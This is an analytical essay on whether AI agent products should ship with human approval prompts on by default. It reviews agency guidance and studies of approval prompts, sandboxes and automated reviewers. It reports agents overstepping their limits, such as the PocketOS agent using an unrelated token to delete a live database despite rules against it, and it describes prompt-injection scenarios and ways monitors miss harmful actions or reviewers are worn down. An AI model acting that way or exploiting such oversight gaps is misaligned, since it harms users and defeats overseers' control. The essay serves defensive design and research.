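In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which covers what AI companies do before release. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

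The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. The agencies advise giving agents only the access they need, restricting their network connections to an approved list and preparing ways to stop them quickly. They also tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weak configurations often. The approval they ask for applies to whole projects. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that training runs, evaluations and deployments should start or resume only once an organisation's leadership is satisfied with the risk. The practices may also apply to deployers, but The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that they focus on "pre-deployment" agents and other non-public systems.

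The definition of a control incident is still relevant to approval defaults because it covers harm without an attacker, which CISA's 2023 definition of secure by default leaves out. An agent that deleted the shop's live database by mistake could cause a control incident if the deletion breached its limits. Leaking the passwords because of a hidden instruction would not count, since NIST, NSA and CISA treat an attacker's prompt injection as an instruction. The same approval prompt could prevent both the deletion and the leak. Of the documents CISA helped write, the May guidance addresses both kinds of harm in products already in use, but it does not specify the starting mode.

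| Document | Main readers | Advice on approval | Advice on shipped defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK NCSC and CISA, November 2023 | Providers of AI systems | Restrict actions; have users confirm before sensitive data goes to an outside service | Yes: most secure option by default, opt-in for riskier capabilities |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Developers, vendors and operators, depending on the stage | Human approval before high-impact actions; designers or operators decide when | Fail-safe behaviour, but no approval mode |
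| Australian Signals Directorate, July 2026 | Businesses and government | Approval points for higher-risk activities | None |
| Australian Signals Directorate, August 2026 | Individuals and makers of online services | A person reviews and approves the agent's actions | None |
| IMDA, May 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents | Approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions; deny if the approval system fails | Only in examples of existing products |
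| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate agents | Leadership approves the start or restart of a run | None; concerns training and evaluation |

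## Does the doctrine require approval by default? The argument premise by premise

No agency document described so far tells a vendor to ship an agent product with approval prompts switched on. Anyone who thinks the doctrine implies this has to argue for it, and the argument needs four premises:

1. Agent products fall under the secure-by-default doctrine.
2. The doctrine asks that products resist prevalent threats without the user having to do anything.
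3. Harmful actions that an agent takes without approval are a prevalent threat.
4. An approval prompt is the control that stops those actions.

If all four premises are true, approval should be on by default. Premise 4 depends on how well approval prompts work compared with sandboxes and automated checks. The other three depend mostly on what the doctrine covers.

### Premise 1: agent products fall under the doctrine

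The October 2023 guide covers AI, but CISA and its partners said that some of its practices, though not its three principles, might need to change. An approval default is a practice, so a vendor could accept the principle that it owns its customers' security outcomes and still argue that advice about logins and passwords doesn't carry over to a product whose purpose is to act for someone.

That objection has some force. Most of the defaults in the guide, such as a unique password or a free audit log, are little trouble for users and don't take away anything they wanted from the product. But people install agents to get work done without being interrupted, so a default that interrupts them takes away part of what they wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concede that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents".

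But the allowance for modification could make defaults stricter as easily as looser. CISA and its partners prefer removing a whole class of flaw to patching flaws one at a time. In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. To prevent this, they recommend parameterised queries, which send the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction.

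Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but a language model can't separate instructions from other text the way a database can. The six agencies recommend input filters and a clear ranking of instructions, but they expect input controls only to "partially mitigate" many common risks. If vendors can't yet remove the flaw, they have to rely more on protections around the model, including the product's default settings.

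The six agencies also reject the idea that AI security is a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems face many of the same threats as other IT systems, and that an agent's autonomy can amplify them. They are addressing organisations that adopt agents, but the reasoning applies equally to the companies that sell them.

Premise 1 therefore holds, although it covers more companies than the argument needs. Someone using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, may run an Anthropic model on a project that a third company hosts. The doctrine applies to all three companies because they all make software. Only Cursor chooses the approval default, but the hosting company chooses other defaults that can matter just as much, such as how much an access key can do.

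### Premise 2: protection without the user doing anything

Premise 2 is close to the definition of secure by default, under which products protect people "without end-users having to take additional steps to secure them". The usual objection is that someone who installs an autonomous tool knows it acts autonomously and has already chosen the risk.

This is plainly true for some users. Cursor's *Run modes* describes a mode, "Run Everything", that runs every tool call automatically, with no sandbox and no second model checking it. Cursor suggests it for people who "accept the risk and want zero prompts". In *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply about an earlier version called the same mode "not recommended" and recommended running commands in a sandbox. A user who picks "Run Everything" after reading either description has made a choice.

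Installing the product is different from choosing to leave a safe default. The doctrine's warning is for customers who make that choice, so if an agent starts in its loosest mode, the user never reaches the point at which the warning is due. The vendor can infer from the installation that the user wants help with their code, but not whether they would let the agent delete a remote database.

People also need to know what risk they are accepting. With an agent, that risk depends on details of the surrounding systems that the user may never have examined, such as an old access key left in a file or a test environment that shares storage with the live one. The vendor can't see these details either. Since neither side knows how much damage the agent could do on its first day, a cautious starting mode makes sense even for an experienced user.

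CISA and its partners advise organisations to put any decision to accept a product's risks in writing, have a senior executive approve it and report it to the board regularly. A developer who clicks through an installer has done none of this on the company's behalf. These steps make no sense for a freelancer, but a freelancer also has nobody else to notice that the starting mode is too loose. The user's consent also does not cover other people. In the invented example, the online shop's customers could lose their passwords without having installed anything.

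If the user's choice matters, the setting also has to persist. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, another thread on the company's forum, a user reported that they always chose the mode that runs only pre-approved commands, but the setting kept reverting to one in which a second model reviews riskier calls. They wrote that the editor then began running commands without approval, and one deleted a database. They had changed the setting back at least ten times and did not know why it kept reverting. If this single, unconfirmed report is accurate, the product overrode the user's choice of a more cautious mode. CISA and its partners recommend that applications continually evaluate their settings, including those the customer has chosen, and clearly show the resulting risks. A visible sign of the current mode would have helped this user.

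An objection that is harder to answer is that premise 2 undermines the argument's conclusion. If a product must protect people without any effort from them, it seems it should also spare them the effort of answering prompts. The agencies want to save customers from having to "constantly perform monitoring", which fairly describes answering 18 prompts during one coding task.

The best reply is that the definition refers to steps that *secure the product*, meaning configuration, not to every step a person takes while using it. The agencies recommend a second login step, which also requires the user to act each time. This reply removes the contradiction, but it leaves the case for approval prompts weak, because they are justified only if no easier control protects the user equally well. Whether such a control exists is a question for premise 4.

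### Premise 3: attacks

As worded, premise 3 confuses the threat with the missing safeguard. An agent can run hundreds of commands without approval and do no harm. The threat is whatever makes a command harmful, which may be an attacker steering the agent or the agent's own mistake. The doctrine treats these two causes very differently.

Attacks fit the 2023 definition if prompt injection counts as "prevalent", and a vendor could fairly ask for figures showing that it does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe several ways to inject instructions, but they don't estimate how often attackers succeed against agents in everyday use. They explain that such an estimate would be hard to make because threat intelligence on agents is still developing, existing frameworks concentrate on flaws in language models, and industry reports emphasise misuse of AI platforms over threats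 specific to agents. The agencies warn that some attack methods may therefore be undocumented.

Some attacks may also go unnoticed. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to an agent that handles purchasing, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to detect the fraud.

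IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident. The incidents caused data exposure, operational disruption and financial losses. The figure suggests that such incidents are common, but it doesn't separate attacks from accidents, so it can't show how common prompt injection is.

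The definition does not depend entirely on incident counts, however. Its first sentence refers to "prevalent exploitation techniques", but the next calls for protection against "the most prevalent threats and vulnerabilities", and a vulnerability can be widespread even if attacks on it are rare. Prompt injection is at least a widespread vulnerability, since the six agencies say that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the language models at their core. Premise 3 therefore holds for attacks under the second sentence even without figures, though it is plausible but unproven under the first.

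The broader reading fits the rest of the 2023 guide better. CISA and its partners criticize manufacturers for historically relying on fixing vulnerabilities after customers had deployed the product. A vendor that waited for reliable statistics before adding a protective default would have to gather them from its customers' losses.

The word "prevalent" has to exclude some attacks, because no default can guard against every conceivable one. There is a good case for counting prompt injection as prevalent, because an attacker needs only to put text where an agent will read it, and nearly every agent reads outside material as part of its job.

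### Premise 3: accidents and the PocketOS deletion

The best-documented accident happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. It appears to be the accident that Crowell & Moring cited when discussing the six agencies' guidance.

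Crane was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's flagship model. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. In response, it tried to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a key that lets software act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses. With a single request to Railway, the agent used it to delete the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds. Nobody had asked for the deletion, and nothing in Crane's account suggests an attacker was involved.

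Crane reported that his most recent recoverable backup was three months old. The next day was a Saturday, and customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no records for them. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's version, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, differs from Crane's. Abdelwahab writes that Railway later recovered all of the data, and that the backups had only looked unavailable because the deletion carried over to them. He also disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token gave complete control of an account. He says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" produced a token with more access than the work required.

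That admission describes an insecure default in a second company's product. A customer who took the easiest route got a key that could delete everything in the account. Railway's dashboard also let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its interface for software carried out deletions immediately. Abdelwahab explains that Railway built this interface for scripts and for people who know why they are running a command, whereas an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift. His explanation also supports premise 1, because a product designed before agents existed can become unsafe by default when agents start to use it.

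The case can't show that a loose approval default caused the loss, or that a stricter one would have prevented it, because neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions which approval mode Cursor was using. Crane wrote that the Railway token had "blanket authority" and that the missing confirmation was on Railway's side. IT Brew instead reports him as claiming that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation, which makes the case look like direct evidence about approval settings.

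The PocketOS incident does show that written instructions are a poor safeguard. PocketOS had put safety rules in the project's configuration, and Cursor had its own instructions against destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. This is good evidence that the model had received the rules, but weaker evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model generated the text afterwards in answer to a question. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

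Raj's *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds* also describes incidents before the one at PocketOS, including a Cursor agent that deleted files in December 2025 after its user had told it not to run anything, and an agent from the coding company Replit that deleted the live database of the startup SaaStr. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased a finished season. Journalists pick the dramatic cases, so these reports can't be used to estimate how often such accidents happen, but they make it hard to dismiss the risk as theoretical.

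### How the two documents treat attacks and accidents

The 2023 definition covers only malicious activity, so the PocketOS deletion falls outside it. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is broader, and considers threats and vulnerabilities as well as "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour". In one of its examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The agent would be following its instruction in a narrow sense, with no attacker involved.

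Some cases fall between the two. The agencies imagine an agent that installs software patches and has broad access to a company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no authority over them. The 2023 definition applies because the harm comes from an attacker, even though the request contains no hidden text and the agent doesn't malfunction.

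The same weakness can allow both attacks and accidents. A hidden instruction could have told the PocketOS agent to look for tokens and delete the volume, using the same over-powerful key and instant deletion as in the accident. A vendor that closed this route to attackers would also have prevented the accident, so the 2023 doctrine gives some protection against mistakes as a side effect.

The protection has gaps, though. A vendor worried only about attackers might build a check that flags actions traceable to outside material, such as a web page or an email, and allows whatever follows from the user's own request. That check would probably have allowed the PocketOS deletion, which grew out of a task the user had set.

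Premise 3 therefore needs a different source for each cause of harm. For attacks, the 2023 guide makes manufacturers responsible and directly addresses default settings. For accidents, the May 2026 guidance recommends human approval before high-impact actions, but it is written for both vendors and operators and does not specify a starting mode. To conclude that vendors should ship agents with approval on to prevent accidents, one must combine the 2026 document's safeguard with the 2023 guide's assignment of responsibility to manufacturers.

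Combining them this way is reasonable. CISA helped write both documents, and its reasons for placing the burden on manufacturers, such as overloaded IT staff and small firms short of expertise, apply to accidents as much as to attacks. PocketOS was such a firm. But this step is an inference, and none of the agency documents described so far states it explicitly. A vendor could correctly object that the 2023 definition doesn't oblige it to guard against its own agent's mistakes.

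### Is a warning enough, or must the unsupervised mode go?

Even if premises 1 to 3 hold, people could still disagree about how much the doctrine requires. On a weak reading, vendors may ship whatever mode users like best, as long as they warn users of the risk.

This reading has support. CISA and its partners want customers to be aware of what they give up, recommend repeated alerts, and leave the tradeoffs to the customer. Warnings can also work. Crane wrote that Railway's process for creating tokens gave no warning about what his token could do, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known.

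In the guide, however, the warning accompanies a safe default. The agencies write that "a secure configuration should be the default baseline" and that products should automatically enable the most important security controls. In their comparison with cars, the chime reminds drivers to fasten a seat belt that is already installed. A warning on a product that starts in its loosest mode is in effect a short hardening guide, because the user still has to act on it to be safe.

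On a strong reading, the doctrine rules out the unsupervised mode altogether. Supporters of this reading can point out that the agencies prefer building in the most secure option to offering a setting, and want security teams to be able to remove insecure features even when this breaks something for customers. The May 2026 guidance is stricter still in one respect, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to *prevent* agents from taking high-impact actions without human approval, and make no exception for users who would rather not be asked.

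The strong reading is right that no warning can make some combinations acceptable. An agent with no prompts, no sandbox and a key that can delete a company's live data would contradict nearly everything the six agencies recommend. But the strong reading goes too far as an account of the 2023 doctrine. Under the doctrine's definition, customers can leave safe defaults but should add compensating controls when they do. Loosening guides also assume that customers can loosen some settings. The agencies' remarks about removing insecure features concern old ones that manufacturers keep for compatibility, such as outdated network protocols, while an unsupervised mode has good uses. A developer might run an agent without prompts on a disposable machine that holds no keys or valuable data, with the isolation as the compensating control.

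The text supports a position between these readings. The product should start in a mode that resists common attacks, and users may leave it after a clear warning, ideally with some other protection in place. For high-impact actions, the 2026 guidance is closer to the strong reading, at least for organisations. There is no equally firm rule for individuals who work alone.

### What follows if premise 4 fails

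Approval prompts appear only in premise 4. Premises 1 to 3 alone imply that a vendor must switch on *some* control that stops prevalent attacks, without specifying which one. The inference from the 2026 guidance extends this requirement to serious accidents.

Premise 4 could fail because prompts are one of several controls that work. A vendor could then choose among them, and a product with a strong sandbox and few prompts could be secure by default. The premise could also fail because prompts don't work, for instance because people approve whatever appears. The doctrine would then count against relying on them, since the agencies want manufacturers to judge themselves by what happens to customers. Either way, a vendor that dropped prompts would have to put another control in their place.

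The PocketOS case illustrates both possibilities. If Cursor had asked Crane to approve the request, he would have seen a command to delete a volume, which he had not asked for, and he might well have refused. But the command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not indicate that it held live data. Someone who believed the agent was cleaning up a test environment could easily have approved it.

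The two sides also proposed different remedies. Crane wants the service that carries out a deletion to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. Abdelwahab reports that Railway instead extended its dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software, so that a customer can undo them. The delay requires no action from the user beforehand, and it works regardless of the agent, its approval mode or the reason for the deletion. If it had been in place in April, PocketOS could have restored its data with a click.

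An undo period helps much less when an agent sends the shop's passwords to an attacker. The shop can change the passwords, but it cannot take back what the attacker has already read. For such actions, any replacement for the approval prompt has to work before the data leaves.

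## Approval prompts, sandboxes and automated checks as candidates for the secure default

An approval prompt stops a harmful action only if the person who sees it notices the harm and refuses. The fourth premise in the argument for approval by default depends on people usually doing both. A vendor who doubts that they do has three other candidates for the default: asking only when the agent would leave its sandbox, letting an automated check decide, or applying no control.

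### Asking every time

A mode that asks before every action can stop any kind of harm, because each action waits for a person's approval, whatever caused it. In the invented online-shop task, the person could refuse both the message containing the passwords and the deletion of the live database. Four studies from 2026 give some idea of how often people refuse harmful actions when asked.

Anthropic commissioned the largest of these studies, which compared human review with an automated check that the company sells. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers for coding sessions in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of a routine one, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved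 it.

The other three studies are independent of the vendors. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each and varied how much the prompt showed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands, in which some actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave people realistic jobs, such as choosing the best applicant from a set of CVs, with help from an agent that the researchers had compromised, and measured whether people noticed the attack.

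| Study | People | What they faced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One dangerous command among routine coding prompts | 13.6% refused it |
| Hossain and colleagues, plainest prompt | 20 | 12 requests, 6 of them unsafe | Refused 45.0% of unsafe requests |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 20 | 12 requests, 6 of them unsafe | Refused 75.8% of unsafe requests |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 18 actions, 7 beyond the task | Refused 59.6% of the 7 |
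| Li and colleagues | 303 | Work tasks with a compromised agent | 8.6% noticed the attack |

Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have refused more often. But refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end, so habit is the likelier explanation for that fall. Harmful requests were also rarer in Anthropic's study. Its testers met only one, whereas a person who has just refused two unsafe requests expects a third. Everyday work with an agent is closer to Anthropic's design in this respect.

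The content of the prompt matters too. Yan described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money, while coding agents usually show the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and linked 31 of them to prompts that gave the user too little information. For instance, a command that runs a script can look routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

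Sometimes no single approval prompt shows that an action breaks the user's rules. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and it then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all what the user would expect. Only someone who remembers how the agent built the file can see that sending it breaks the user's rule.

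Better prompts help, but they take more time and effort to review. The plainest prompt in that study gave a short description of the action. Most of the improvement came from adding the exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. Unsafe approvals fell from 32.5% to 24.2% when the final version also stated the combined effect of those steps in one place, though with 20 people per version that difference could be chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest prompt, compared with 16 with the plainest, and reported workload rose by more than half. At 33 seconds each, 40 prompts would take 22 minutes and 18 would take 10, which few developers would accept for one bug fix.

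Vendors' approval rates also suggest that users approve prompts without much scrutiny, but they are weaker evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. As Anthropic concedes, most requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they do read some requests. But people also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

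The clearest problem with constant prompts is that people turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, the mode with no prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the product to stop asking about shell commands. In the analysis of file damage, 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval, which some users had accepted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. A vendor that starts everyone in the strictest mode may therefore end up with many users in the loosest one. The user study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also warns about permanent permissions, because a user who repeatedly approves the same action may be tired of being asked rather than comfortable with the action.

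### Asking at the edge of a sandbox

A sandbox reduces the number of prompts without relying on anyone to judge each command. Anthropic added one to Claude Code in October 2025, limiting both the files an agent can change and the servers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents it as a way to ask users less often and protect them better. Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing* reports that it cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing. That figure comes from the vendor and doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

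The evidence is mixed on whether people read approval prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. It compares a guard that asks about five actions with one that asks about hundreds, and argues that the first can be safer, though most people expect the opposite. The reviewer facing hundreds of prompts gets tired and approves a malicious request that the other reviewer would have read. Anthropic's falling refusal rate supports this, but Yan found no sign of it on a smaller scale. People who saw 10 prompts approved 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the task, and people who saw 18 approved 40.3%. The difference between 10 and 18 prompts may be too small for fatigue to show.

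A sandbox prevents some harm even if people read approval prompts no more carefully. In the shop example, with network access turned off, a hidden instruction cannot make the agent send the passwords anywhere unless a person allows the connection. The sandbox has to limit both files and network access, because an agent that can reach any server can leak the files it is allowed to read, and one that can change any file may be able to switch off the network limit.

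A sandbox doesn't prevent harm within its limits, so the agent can still damage the project folder or an outside service that the operator has approved. If PocketOS had listed its hosting company as an approved address, a sandbox would probably have let the deletion request through. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports failures along permitted network paths that led Anthropic to revise its designs. Anthropic still argues for fixed technical limits over reliance on prompts alone.

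Most of the work of sandboxing falls on whoever sets it up. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and some tasks need access that the sandbox exists to prevent. That is a reason for vendors to do the configuring themselves, in line with the secure-by-default doctrine, rather than ship the sandbox switched off.

### Automated checks

Anthropic has replaced the approval prompt with an automated check as the default for most people. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release extended this to every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

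According to Anthropic, the check works in two stages. A model first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the model reviews it again and reasons at length before making a final decision. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the decision, and instructions hidden in a file don't reach the model. A separate probe looks for such instructions in what the agent reads and warns the agent about them.

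Anthropic's published error rates depend heavily on the test:

- On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%.
- On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it missed 5.7%.
- On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.
- On the dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers, it missed 11%, while the testers missed 86.4%.

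In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to clean up a set of changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Careful users are better at judging what they agreed to, because they know what they meant. Anthropic calls the check "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

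*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the check on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Yan cites the study as evidence that automated permission systems miss some such cases. Anthropic's 17% comes from the 52 selected cases, though Ji and colleagues describe it as a rate for production traffic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that Anthropic worked with, attacked the check with artificial examples, and later improvements cut the share it missed from 12% to 7%.

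Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the same models with no check and no approval prompts, so the test provides little evidence of what the check adds. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded when it had full access and 5.83% in Codex's Auto-review mode. Auto-review normally runs with a sandbox as well, so the reviewing model may not account for all of the improvement. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version.

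Evidence from real use is weaker. Of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the harm ratings came from a model.

An automated check takes little of the user's time. If it wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way. The processing costs money, however, and Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for it only when it made the check their default. It still charged some business customers then, but planned to stop. A vendor whose main protection was a paid check or a paid sandbox would fall short of CISA's definition.

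In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They concluded that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and AI reviewers that offer little transparency or control. They also note that attackers can adapt to AI reviewers, whereas a fixed rule produces the same result each time.

### No control

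With no prompts, sandbox or check, the only protection is the model itself. The Trajectory Labs results suggest that some current models resist hidden instructions very well, at least when the attacks were built against an older model, as these were. But the results don't justify shipping agents this way. A default has to be safe with whichever model the user selects, and the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in almost a fifth of attempts. The test also covered only attacks, whereas PocketOS's agent deleted a database with no attacker involved, despite written instructions against destructive commands.

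This mode takes none of the user's time until something goes wrong. Failures matter less on disposable machines, but a vendor can't assume that its customers run agents on them.

### The dispute over a person in the loop

Experts disagree about whether a person has to approve each step. At a federal technology event in October 2026 covered by MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said the human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cutbacks and limited contract support. He wanted agents to do the work with minimal privileges and report back, while the department monitored its networks continuously. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports a similar view from the Black Hat security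 conference and includes a forecast that companies will deploy agents by the thousands.

People cannot give step-by-step approval the attention it requires, which is the best reason to move on from it. Adding agents increases the number of requests without adding reviewers, and Anthropic's testers got worse at reviewing as requests piled up. Attackers can exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

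Supporters of human approval can reply that much of this evidence concerns badly designed prompts. Hossain and colleagues found that people refused far more unsafe requests when the prompt added the action's exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. Products can also show fewer prompts. Li and colleagues found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were quick to check, though ordinary warnings often made people trust the agent more.

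The best reason for approval prompts is that users know what they wanted. The automated check's errors were mostly about whether the user had agreed to an action, which the user knows best. The user may also know things that aren't in any file, such as which customers are waiting for a refund.

But knowing this helps only if the person applies it. Yan's participants had the task in front of them and still approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task when every action needed their approval. They approved 12 of 34 requests to read private messages that nobody had asked the agent to read. Participants reported feeling in control whichever system they used, including one that blocked less than the others, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to whether the safeguards work.

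Phogat and Rojas are closer than their slogans imply. Phogat didn't say that a person must approve every tool call, and Rojas didn't propose leaving agents unwatched. A person can stay involved by setting limits beforehand, reviewing a plan, changing a proposed action or stopping an agent midway. The Singapore Consensus reports that major agent platforms are moving in this direction, and cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. On that evidence, a default should select which decisions to bring to a person, since bringing all of them wastes the attention that the important ones need.

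### Can an AI model decide when a person is asked?

Under the May 2026 guidance, system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Using an AI model as the automated check is in tension with this advice, and products that do so follow it to different degrees.

In Codex, the vendor or operator sets the sandbox boundary, which determines which requests need approval. A model therefore doesn't decide when approval is needed, but an automatic reviewer answers the requests in place of a person. In VS Code's "Assisted permissions", the reviewing model passes to the user whatever it doesn't approve. This brings a person back sooner than the other designs do, but it fits the advice worst because a model decides when to ask the person. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's designers have fixed which calls the model reviews and how many blocked calls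 bring a person back. Within those limits, the model decides whether an action goes ahead.

A vendor could defend all three by arguing that the reviewer is not "the agent", since a different model proposed the action. The guidance only partly supports this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying "a secondary agent to validate new tasks against policy before execution", so they endorse automated checks but also call the checker an agent.

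The purpose of the advice is to keep an agent that has misjudged an action from choosing whether to ask for approval. A second model that sees neither the agent's reasoning nor any hostile text the agent has read is less likely to repeat the mistake. But it still makes the same kind of judgment, and it can be wrong about whether the user consented, which a fixed rule doesn't have to interpret.

The vendor could also say that its designers decided, once and for everyone, that no person needs to approve anything unless the check keeps blocking the agent. That would follow the guidance's advice about who decides, but not its separate recommendation that a person approve high-impact actions beforehand. For high-stakes actions, the agencies want a person's approval in addition to agreement among several agents.

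An automated check therefore complies as an extra layer, or as the main control for moderate-stakes actions, but it can't replace human approval for high-impact ones. A compliant product could require human approval for a fixed list of actions and let a model review the rest. Claude Code does something similar with its "hard denies", a category of actions that its automated check is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. But this protection depends on the model classifying the action correctly.

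Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Because auto mode is the default, users have to know about this advice and act on it, as they would with a hardening guide.

### A required result or a required prompt

Premise 4 is wrong as worded, because an approval prompt is one control among several and often a weak one. The secure-by-default doctrine supports requiring that a product withstand common attacks from the first session without depending on the user's vigilance. A sandbox with few prompts or with a good automated check could achieve this. A product that asked for approval of every action but shipped with its sandbox off might fail if its users approved harmful requests as often as Anthropic's testers did.

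The 2026 guidance names a person's prior approval as the control for high-impact actions. The secure-by-default argument can therefore support a default prompt for a short list of actions, but not for all 40 steps in the example task. It still depends on the inference that vendors, and not only operators, should turn that approval on.

A vendor that claims another control works as well as a prompt also needs evidence. For now, much of the evidence on automated checks comes from Anthropic, whose product it favours, and the independent studies of prompts are small simulations with nothing at stake. The Trajectory Labs test is a reasonable model for better evidence. An outside company ran it on two vendors' products, using scenarios it had kept from Anthropic, although Anthropic paid for the work. A similar test of accidents would have to include cases like the PocketOS deletion, which began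 with the user's own request.

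## What a minimum approval default would contain

A minimum approval default sets the least human approval that an agent product may require in its starting mode. The central rule of the version set out here is that the product holds every high-impact action until a person approves it, unless somebody has changed the settings. High-impact actions are those whose errors would be damaging or hard to reverse. No government agency has published such a minimum. Several parts of this version come from CISA's 2023 guide and the 2026 joint guidance, and the rest are inferences from them.

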